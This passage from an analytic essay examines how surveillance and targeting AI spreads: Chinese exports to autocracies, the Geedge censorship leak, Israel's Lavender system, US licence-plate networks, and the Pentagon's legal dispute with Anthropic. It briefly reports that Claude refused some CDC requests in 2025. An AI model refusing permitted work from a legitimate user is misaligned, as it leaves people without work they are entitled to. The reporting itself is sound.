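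American companies' own restrictions do not explain the contrast with China. Of the 23 American companies in the data, Microsoft, IBM and Google adopted policies against some of these sales, but the first of these policies came in 2018. American sales already leaned clearly towards mature democracies in deals up to 2017 (−0.230), so the customers gained after that must have included relatively more autocracies and weak democracies. The Chinese tilt in the opposite direction was 0.166 in deals up to 2017, and it loses statistical significance at the 5% level when the data are limited to those years.

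### Purchases after unrest

Beraja and colleagues also compared purchases with a count of political unrest based on news reports. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the government was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Purchases did not rise before the unrest, and they were not significantly different in the two years after it.

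During unrest, mature democracies did not buy more surveillance AI from China, and autocracies and weak democracies did not buy more from the United States. Imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to imports of Chinese surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. This suggests that governments facing unrest wanted tools of control, and that their purchases were not simply a side effect of closer ties with China.

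The evidence is limited. The estimate without extra controls is not significant at the 5% level, and the others barely are. Annual data can't show whether a deal came before or after unrest in the same year. The count of unrest includes threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

Election quality fell further in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both have been part of a move towards tighter political control, and they do not claim that the purchases caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain decline among autocracies and weak democracies that bought from the United States. One of the 21 heavier buyers of Chinese systems during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers,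 a difference of only four countries.

All of these results depend on announced deals. If American companies keep quiet about sales to autocracies, the data would understate those sales, although China still stands out when Beraja and colleagues compare it only with exporters other than the United States. The researchers have prices for only about 5% of deals. The median price among these was $22.5 million for Chinese contracts and $21.5 million for others, but a count of deals could still hide large differences in scale. The count also includes sales to private companies, and some of the deals have little to do with repression, such as a German company's security system for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao.

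### From buying a system to using it

*Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* reviews estimates that between 47 and 65 countries had bought the AI surveillance components of Chinese smart cities, but warns that none of these figures shows whether or how those countries use them.

Carter and Carter looked for signs that the technology from 153 Huawei projects was used. The projects were in 64 countries and were worth about $1.6 billion between 2000 and 2017. Most of the money went on telecommunications, so the study covers more than surveillance AI. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without a project, using data from countries that had not received one.

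In autocracies, internet filtering, shutdowns, monitoring of social media and arrests for online posts all increased after the projects. The increases equaled 10% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. In democracies, the projects had no clear or consistent effect.

These ratings come from experts, who might have assumed that repression had grown because they saw a large Chinese presence. But Carter and Carter found no similar effect after Chinese aid or arms transfers, and none from the general spread of internet access. That makes it more likely that autocrats used the equipment they had bought, but it doesn't show whether the equipment reduced unrest.

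Institutions can limit such use, as they did in Costa Rica. The country was one of the largest recipients of Huawei projects. In 2018 its president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, several senior officials resigned, and the president disbanded the unit.

The most recent large study of buyers covers Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Institute of Development Studies published it in March 2026, with Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts as editors (Shinn, *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries*, 2026). The 11 governments had paid Chinese companies at least $2 billion for smart city surveillance, according to *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (Inter Press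 Service, 2026).

Nigeria spent the most, about $470 million for 10,000 cameras. That is about $47,000 per camera, which suggests that much of the money paid for networks, control rooms and other equipment. Egypt had 6,000 cameras, and Algeria and Uganda had about 5,000 each, according to *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026) from ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command.

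Accounts differ on why the governments wanted the systems. ADF reported that the researchers concluded governments had deployed them mainly to monitor activists and stifle opposition, not to reduce crime. According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers found that governments had frequently repurposed systems marketed for public safety. A government that bought cameras to fight crime and later turned them on its opponents did not necessarily import a plan for repression.

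The study set out to map Chinese systems, so it can't show what share of the African market China holds. An earlier study of surveillance technology more broadly, by the same institute, reported that Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia were together spending at least $1 billion a year on contracts with companies in the United States, Britain, China, the European Union and Israel (Institute of Development Studies, *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*, 2023).

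### The Geedge files

In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They showed in unusual detail how Geedge works with foreign governments. Fang Binxing, a co-founder of Geedge, is often called the father of the Great Firewall, the system that censors China's internet. Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one unidentified country, according to InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the leak.

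Geedge's main product is a gateway that telecommunications operators install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic, according to *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025). Other Geedge software lets security agencies search for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which help users get around censorship, and then issue new blocking rules. *Exporting the Great Firewall*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, reports that operators in Myanmar monitor up to 81 million connections at once. The number of people monitored is presumably much smaller, because one phone can open many connections.

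Geedge's employees manage the systems remotely from China, and the company shares data about its clients' internet users with students at the laboratory, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). Geedge also keeps a common list of VPN servers found through all its deployments, so once one government has exposed a server, the others can block it almost immediately. This has some of the effects of direct cooperation, even though the governments need not deal with one another.

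Tong and Cai argue that governments which adopt Geedge's products also move toward Beijing's idea of "normal" internet governance. The leak itself is weak evidence for that, because customers can decide for themselves which VPNs and similar tools to block, and the files contain no explicit orders from the Chinese state.

Pakistan already had a filtering system from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Geedge took over after Sandvine left the country and reportedly reused some of its hardware, according to a summary by Lantern (2025). Pakistan's government evidently did not need China's example to consider internet filtering acceptable. Geedge may have given it a more powerful filter, or saved it from looking for another supplier.

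### Spyware and Western components

Israeli and European companies have been among the best-known sellers of spyware. Pegasus, made by Israel's NSO Group, can take over a phone and read messages on the device itself, so encryption in transit does not protect them. Israel's defence ministry licenses its export. Senior politicians in Hungary and Poland have acknowledged that their governments bought it.

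Files leaked in 2015 from the Italian company Hacking Team showed that its spyware customers included Ethiopia and Sudan. Years later, the Geedge leak exposed Ethiopia's purchases from China. Ethiopia's government seems to have wanted the capability and cared little whether the seller was based in a democracy.

Western technology has also helped build China's own surveillance system. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese police for years, and that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on the design of a national policing system. Chinese companies later developed and exported their own surveillance products, but foreign companies also contributed to the trade.

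The same month, Follow the Money's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025) reported on links between Geedge and European companies. One of them, Thales, replied that it "has nothing to do with the surveillance function" of Geedge's product and that Geedge's software could work without the Thales product. If that is right, the Thales product mattered less to the spread of surveillance than a component Geedge would have struggled to replace.

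### Whether a sale carries a justification

Some researchers think China is exporting a way of governing along with its surveillance equipment. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens wrote in the Financial Times that showing off its tools lets Beijing "normalise its surveillance state as a public security good" (quoted in the Strauss Center's *China Sells Its ‘Peaceful China’ Security Strategy to the World*, 2025). China says it has become one of the safest countries in the world and wants to share its expertise.

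Police training is probably the best evidence for this view. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) counts 863 training events between 2000 and 2025, attended by officers from at least 138 countries. The annual number rose from 14 in 2010 to 138 in 2019, then fell sharply during the pandemic. At a work conference in 2019, Chinese officials linked foreign police training to "telling the story of Safe China". In October 2026, the Strauss Center described a report on police training facilities that China had built in at least four countries, including Costa Rica and Uzbekistan.

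Officers on these courses learn techniques and hear a justification, but the number of courses doesn't show whether they accept it or do anything differently at home. The courses also vary widely. Some trained the presidential guard of the Central African Republic, while those for Australia and Western European countries were fairly superficial and often about language. The programme also covers drug investigations and other ordinary police work.

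Other researchers put more weight on the buyers. Greitens herself titled a 2020 Brookings Institution paper *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*. In a 2020 commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein argued that the governments of Uganda and Serbia had strong reasons of their own to use digital tools against opponents, and that China was a willing partner. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) also attributes purchases to availability, affordable finance and local security needs, but warns against romanticising African governments' freedom to choose.

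The data mostly favour this second view. Carter and Carter found that Huawei projects went disproportionately to populous countries, poorer countries and countries that already received Chinese aid. Once they accounted for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive a project. This is compatible with the tilt towards autocracies that Beraja and colleagues found in facial recognition, because autocrats have a particular use for that technology, while ordinary telecommunications equipment is useful to any government. Both results, along with the purchases during unrest, make sense if governments buy what they need from whoever offers good terms.

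Venezuela is the clearest exception. ZTE, another Chinese company, helped the Venezuelan government create a "fatherland card" that records people's voting, party membership, social media use and medical histories. "What we saw in China changed everything," said a Venezuelan technical adviser, who was later accused of treason after objecting to the project. If the adviser was right, officials adopted a new aim after seeing how China governed its own people, and bought the technology as a result. But this is one person's account, and Venezuela's government had its own reasons to reward supporters and watch opponents.

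There is little evidence that China's example encouraged other governments to buy surveillance systems by making them expect less criticism. In February 2017, during a conflict in its English-speaking regions, Cameroon's government announced a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras on the front page of its main newspaper, so it evidently did not fear embarrassment. But there is no evidence that such fear had held it back earlier. In Mauritius, Huawei's contract required the police to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about the project, which suggests that someone still expected objections.

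A sale therefore seems to give the buyer mainly a capability rather than a justification. Nearly every government already has "public safety" as a justification, and sellers in any country can use it too. China's version of it may help a government defend a purchase at home, but most buyers do not seem to have needed it to decide to buy.

### What use at home adds

China's surveillance of its own people can still affect other countries by improving the surveillance software that Chinese companies sell abroad. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition companies which won contracts with Chinese police became more likely to export. The contracts gave them money and access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train their software. Companies without such contracts would find it harder to collect as much data.

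Use at home also gives companies a track record to show foreign buyers. Hikvision and iFlytek worked with the authorities in Xinjiang, where China has subjected the Uyghur minority to mass surveillance and detention. The American think tank CNAS (2021) argued that such companies and the Chinese state both benefit from marketing these tools abroad as "tried and true". In 2015, the Chinese ambassador gave Uganda's president a small camera system for Kampala. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance, likened the system to equipment that had improved "the efficiency of Uighur police" in Xinjiang's capital.

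Geedge has continued this testing with pilot projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. It can send features developed there to foreign customers as software updates, so a government may receive new powers long after it signed the contract. Domestic use also trains engineers and police officers to run the systems, and they can then train others.

How much difference Chinese exports made depends on what buyers would have done without them. Wealthier governments could probably have bought similar cameras from Germany, Israel or the United States, perhaps at a higher price, but poorer ones may have had fewer options. Chinese banks typically financed the African systems with loans that required governments to buy Chinese technology and services.

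The evidence on finance is mixed, however. Carter and Carter found that countries receiving Chinese aid were more likely to get Huawei projects, but Beraja and colleagues found that they were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. A better test would follow governments that sought a Chinese loan for a safe city and failed to get one. If most of them bought a similar system elsewhere within a few years, Chinese supply mainly changed the price and timing. If most went without, Chinese supply spread AI surveillance to places that would not otherwise have had it.

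## AI in targeting and policing by leading states since 2023

Few specific rules cover the use of AI to choose targets or search for people, so the first governments to do this on a large scale may be making it normal for others, even if they never defend it in public.

### How repeated practice can create a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle starts with campaigners who argue for a new norm. Bode and Huelss (2018) pointed out in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* that some norms may emerge without such argument. They studied autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. While diplomats debate these weapons, armies are already designing, testing and using them, and so developing their own ideas of what normal use is.

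Bode and Huelss distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is right, from procedural norms, which concern what works well for an organisation. Procedural norms can gradually change what a fundamental norm means. For example, most governments could agree that a person should control the decision to kill, but control comes in degrees. Bode and Huelss cite the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who described five levels. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking. At a looser level, a person chooses from a list of targets that a program suggests. At a still looser level, the program chooses the target and a person has limited time to veto the attack. If armies settle on lists and vetoes because they are faster, "human control" will come to mean a quick approval, even though no government proposed that change.

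If the argument is right, armies that use AI for targeting would keep human approval in their rules but put less time and thought into each approval. Governments would also find it harder to agree on binding rules later, because those rules would have to forbid what armies already do.

Vague rules make this kind of drift easier. When Bode and Huelss wrote, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It classed a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if a human operator had selected the target or group of targets, but it hardly defined selection. An officer who accepted a program's suggestion within seconds could arguably count as having selected the target.

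Bode and Huelss's later book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), uses drones as an earlier example. They argue that access to armed drones seems to have made targeted killing look acceptable to some states, although the practice fell far short of becoming customary law. Many more governments acquired the aircraft than adopted the American legal argument. The book helps explain this gap because, in their view, practice can change expectations even when hardly anyone endorses the legal case for it.

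To show that a common practice is a norm, a researcher would need evidence that people regard it as proper. Training manuals might prescribe it, for instance, or commanders might reprimand officers who take longer over their decisions. Without such evidence, several armies may be doing the same thing only because it is quick. Other countries also have to know about a practice before it can influence them. Outsiders can see the results of a drone strike, but few know how long an analyst spent approving it. A procedural norm could therefore take hold in one army and spread only through leaks, joint operations or sales of targeting software.

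### From data to a list of targets

Software can recommend targets without controlling any weapons. An army gathers data about a population, such as phone records and addresses, and the software scores people by how closely they resemble known members of an armed group. Commanders choose a cut-off score, and everyone above it goes on a list for analysts to check. Lowering the cut-off produces more targets and more mistakes, because the evidence against the added people is weaker.

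The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military's Unit 8200 developed to identify suspected militants in Gaza. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reviewed investigative reporting and official statements about the system. The signs that could make someone a target included changing phones and addresses every few months, which is common among civilians during a war. The military's definition of a target was loose, and the system had a 10% margin of error.

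That figure could mean very different things. The natural reading is that one name in ten was wrong, in which case a list of 1,000 people would include 100 who were not militants. But if the system wrongly listed one in ten of all civilians, most of the list would be wrong:

$$\text{share of list that is wrong} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + sp}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the population who are militants, $s$ is the share of militants the system lists, and $f$ is the share of everyone else it lists. If 2% of 100,000 adults are militants, a system that lists 90% of them and 10% of everyone else would produce 1,800 correct names and 9,800 wrong ones, so about 84% of the list would be wrong. An error rate is therefore of little use for judging the danger to civilians unless it is clear what it is a percentage of.

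A careful human check could remove many of these mistakes. The Israeli military has said that its analysts verify whether each target meets the criteria in international law and in its own directives. But according to reporting cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts bypassed this review to meet performance standards and spent only 20 seconds confirming that the person was male. That check would miss every man the system had listed by mistake.

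Both accounts could be partly true, since the directives may require a full review that analysts under pressure do not carry out. If the reporting is right, it closely fits Bode and Huelss's prediction that human approval would remain a rule while what it involved changed. However, the reporting covers only one army in one war. The Israeli military defended the full review and did not argue that 20 seconds was enough, so its public position offers other governments a stricter precedent than its reported practice does.

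U.S. intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

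On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) states that, according to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

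A language model can contribute to an operation without recommending targets, for example by translating documents or summarising reports. The Maduro operation is therefore weak evidence that the United States uses AI to recommend people as targets, as Israel reportedly did with Lavender. The episode mattered more because the Pentagon later cited it as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

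Until late 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic worked together closely. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security risk at the time.

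In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

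On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its AI model, Claude, without restrictions.

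Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3. On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. A California judge blocked one designation in late March while the case continued. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other, saying it would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings in the two cases were also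 opposite.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes, under a broader definition that requires no bad motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
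| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, a response after the decision was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The two rulings on whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk conflict less than they appear to, because they use different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts mainly disagree about why the government acted.

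Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, relied partly on the Pentagon's conduct. It had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling the company a threat. After the designation, it kept negotiating, telling Anthropic "we are very close here", and was still discussing collaboration on a newer model, Mythos. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after the Pentagon deployed it, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

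The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to how Anthropic makes Claude. Even without a remote off switch, Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it can't rely on models "trapped in amber". The court held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

A minor incident gives the government's worry some basis. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A model's training or safeguards can therefore get in a government user's way. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, however, and nothing suggested that the company had acted in bad faith.

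Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to a rehearing, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

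### What a win for either side would establish

According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses of its technology, and that the software might contain restrictions unknown to the government. On this view, elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how an army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argued that Judge Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

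Anthropic argues that its limits were open terms in a contract, which the Pentagon could have declined by choosing another supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company's petition warns that the D.C. Circuit's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of hostility. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, expected whichever company replaces Anthropic to face the same choice between accepting the government's terms and risking the Pentagon's label. The trade association CCIA, which had backed Anthropic, said in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain of their position.

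If "any lawful use" becomes the standard, the law will be the main limit on what the American military does with commercial AI. Suppose an agency may legally buy records of where people's phones have been. A few analysts could use them to follow a handful of suspects, while a language model could turn the same records into profiles of millions of people. Each step might be lawful even though nobody had decided that profiling on that scale should be. Anthropic had this sort of gap in mind when it said that surveillance law was not written for AI.

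Anthropic's limits were narrow, however. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans. The limit on autonomous warfare would not obviously have covered a system like Lavender, in which a person approves each name, even if very quickly. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce either limit and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The Pentagon would not have to accept such terms if Anthropic won either, since Judge Lin confirmed that it may choose any AI supplier. If other companies will sell without restrictions, one company's refusal changes who supplies the tool and perhaps how soon, but may not change how the military uses it.

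### Policing and intelligence at home

The AI used in American policing is often privately owned. Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read licence plates and operates in more than 6,000 cities, according to Sania and colleagues. Businesses, homeowners' associations and private citizens own the data that their cameras collect, and the police can search it. The network also connects to national databases, including one run by the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Many national police databases are reportedly out of date or contain errors, so the police could stop an innocent driver because of an old entry.

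Privately collected data can also weaken legal protections. Even if a state restricts how police share licence-plate data, federal agencies can get around the restriction through informal arrangements between private camera owners and police officers. Officers must record a reason for each search, but investigations found that the reasons were often too vague for an audit to catch misuse, and Flock itself cannot detect users who abuse the system. The United States has ended up with something close to a national tracking network without anyone having to argue for one publicly.

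Access to such data also matters in immigration enforcement. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes recent scrutiny of tools that developers are building to help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) identify people to deport. Like military target recommendation software, such tools narrow a large population down to a list of people for officials to act on. Nobody can correct a mistaken killing, but a person facing deportation may be able to challenge a mistake before a judge, provided they have time to do so before removal.

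In Britain, 13 local police forces use vans with cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with those of wanted people. University of Essex researchers who audited the technology found that officers had wide freedom to decide when its use was proportionate, and that procedures differed between deployments. Britain has no specific law on facial recognition and relies on a patchwork of recommendations. The government was still working out a policy in November 2026, well after some forces had begun using the vans routinely.

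Of these domestic cases, the British vans are probably the best test of whether practice creates norms. If Parliament eventually writes current police procedures into law, that would support Bode and Huelss, while limits that forced the police to give up much of what they now do would count against them. The British pilots were fairly open and their results are public, so legislators have more information about them than about most systems of this kind.

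Much less is public about intelligence agencies. Their use of Claude shows that they have adopted general-purpose AI, and Anthropic's usage policy shows that it expected them to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude. But the policy does not show how often agencies use Claude or whose messages they feed into it. Anthropic warned that mass surveillance with Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The version made for national security customers records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so it would not know if such over-collection happened.

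### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues compared Lavender, Flock and the British vans with three other systems to find out whether features that help governments act in authoritarian ways appear only in autocracies. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, and looked for features that made coercion easier or weakened accountability.

| System | Stated purpose | One finding | Current state |
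|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender (Israel, in Gaza) | Identify militants | Analysts reportedly skipped the required review | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Flock (United States) | Read licence plates | Vague search reasons defeat audits | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans (Britain) | Find suspects | Officers have wide discretion | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck (Amsterdam) | Detect welfare fraud | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | Ended after bias audits |
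| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (Xinjiang, China) | Identify security threats | Combines medical, location and other data on Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera (Moscow) | Let metro passengers pay by face | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 | Expanding |

The researchers found features such as widespread data sharing, legal gaps and weak human checks in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations. They had expected clear differences between the two, and conclude that a country's type of government is a poor guide to these risks on its own.

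That conclusion is only partly convincing. Sania and colleagues chose systems for surveillance, predictive policing or information control, so all six were likely to have some worrying features. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left those that might prevent them, such as independent courts, for later research. Bernard points out that the results still differ by type of government. Control of information and repression before any protest appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that existed mostly on paper were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. A licence-plate network with poor audits is a serious concern, but much less serious than a system that helps send members of an ethnic minority to detention camps.

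The evidence is also uneven. The researchers relied on public sources, most of which they examined in July and August 2025, and could study only systems with enough material in English. They found little about how most of the systems had been tested. Surprisingly, more technical detail was available about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's cameras.

The comparison shows that systems in different countries share similar features, but it was not designed to show whether one country copied another. Several of the systems, including Lavender, Flock and the Xinjiang platform, followed security crises, which suggests that governments may have adopted similar tools independently. Private vendors and public-private partnerships supplied most of the systems, so features could have spread through the industry without any government studying what another had done.

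### Whether other governments have followed

China's use of surveillance AI at home predates most of these Western practices. Its draft counterterrorism law of 2014 provided for it. Russia was using the Sfera facial recognition system against protesters by 2022. A government that adopts facial recognition today can therefore learn from older authoritarian examples, and its system is not necessarily a copy of something the United States or Britain did after 2023.

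Hong Kong has cited Western policing by comparing its cameras with Britain's. Mainland China was a closer and more obvious model for linking public cameras to national security, but Britain's example is probably more useful for answering foreign critics. Governments may therefore cite a precedent because they find it respectable, whether or not they learned from it. If this is common, official justifications will cite Western practice more often than its real influence warrants.

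Warnings about copying are a different kind of evidence. Bode and Huelss forecast that established practice could make new rules on autonomous weapons harder to agree on. Sania and colleagues write that digital authoritarianism is spreading even among liberal democracies, and point to the international trade in surveillance technology. That trade is better evidence that the technology is being supplied than that governments are imitating each other. Judge Henderson's warning concerned other American contractors, not foreign governments.

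If other governments copied the Pentagon's policy, its distinctive wording would make the copying fairly easy to trace. A foreign defence ministry that began requiring "any lawful use" in AI contracts after January 2026 would probably have borrowed the idea, particularly if it works closely with the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may be even more useful to other governments. If a company is a security risk because it trains each new version of its model, then every American company that sells AI to a foreign government is a risk to that government. A government that wanted to exclude American AI could quote an American court to justify the decision, though it might well have already made it.

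Official statements would be a poor guide to the spread of rapid target approval. An army that copied the reported use of Lavender could hardly cite Israel as a precedent, because the Israeli military says its analysts review targets properly. Better evidence would be contracts for similar software, joint training and a sharp rise in the number of targets each analyst approves. Other armies may instead have been deterred from copying the practice. According to unconfirmed reports, Israel stopped using Lavender partly because of international pressure, which would suggest that armies still face consequences for approving targets this quickly once outsiders learn of it.

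## Whether restraint spreads too

If governments copy a leading state's abuses because its example changes what they expect, its restraint should influence them too. If it doesn't, its abuses may not influence them either, and the claim about precedent becomes harder to believe.

Bad examples could spread faster than good ones even if governments paid equal attention to both, because a government that copies a surveillance system gains something it wanted, while one that copies a ban gives something up. Restraint can still discourage a practice by keeping the expected penalty for it high, and governments can learn from a well-drafted ban. But a leading state that refuses to sell a tool limits the tool's supply only if other sellers refuse too. A government can also sign a declaration of restraint without changing its behavior, either because it never planned to do what the declaration forbids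 or because it does not intend to stop.

### Commercial spyware

In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States, or that foreign governments were likely to misuse, for instance against journalists and dissidents. The executive order did not cover hacking tools that agencies built themselves. It put pressure on spyware companies mostly through the risk of losing the American government as a customer if they sold to repressive governments. The government was also acting in its own interest, since it suspected or had confirmed that spyware had targeted at least 50 of its personnel abroad.

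Three days later, 11 governments, including the United States, Britain and France, promised in a joint statement to limit their own use of spyware and to keep it from likely abusers. Ten more had joined by September 2024. Britain and France also started the Pall Mall Process, which produced a voluntary code for states in 2025 and guidelines for companies on November 11, 2026. The United States signed on to the guidelines, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). The guidelines recommend that companies obey export controls, assess risks and keep checking who can use their products. Access Now, a digital rights group, had wanted mandatory "kill switches".

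Most of the governments that joined these efforts are democracies, but some, including Greece, Italy and Poland, had spyware scandals of their own. All three backed the Pall Mall declaration of February 2024, but Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, did not.

Poland did change its conduct, but the change began with an election in late 2023, when the government that had bought Pegasus lost power. Its successor investigated the purchases and joined the American-led statement a few months later. In Italy, a parliamentary committee confirmed in 2025 that the intelligence services had used spyware from Paragon, an Israeli-founded company, against activists who rescued migrants at sea. Paragon stopped serving Italy after the scandal broke. The company wanted American government business and advertised that it sold only to democracies, so its withdrawal is some evidence that the order's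 commercial incentive worked.

The American commitment has weakened since. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, and the Biden administration paused it to check whether the contract complied with the order. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. That December it removed sanctions from three people linked to Intellexa, another spyware group. In August 2026 it announced a programme that gives vetted private companies a more active role against transnational criminal groups, as Robles (2026) reported in *The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals*. The programme doesn't necessarily conflict with the Pall Mall guidelines, which ask for oversight of private hacking rather than an end to it.

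It is hard to tell whether the Pall Mall commitments have changed what other governments do. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries were taking steps at home but that there was no clear way to track them. A government can therefore sign the code and carry on as before with little risk that anyone will notice.

### Europe's facial recognition rules and Hungary

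Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. Police may still use it to look for missing people and for victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes listed in the act that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, and their country must have passed a law allowing this.

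Police hunting a murderer could therefore scan the faces in a railway station if a judge agreed, but they could not scan a crowd to find out who had joined a banned march. The ban covers only identification on the spot or after a short delay, so police may run recorded footage through the same software later, under looser rules.

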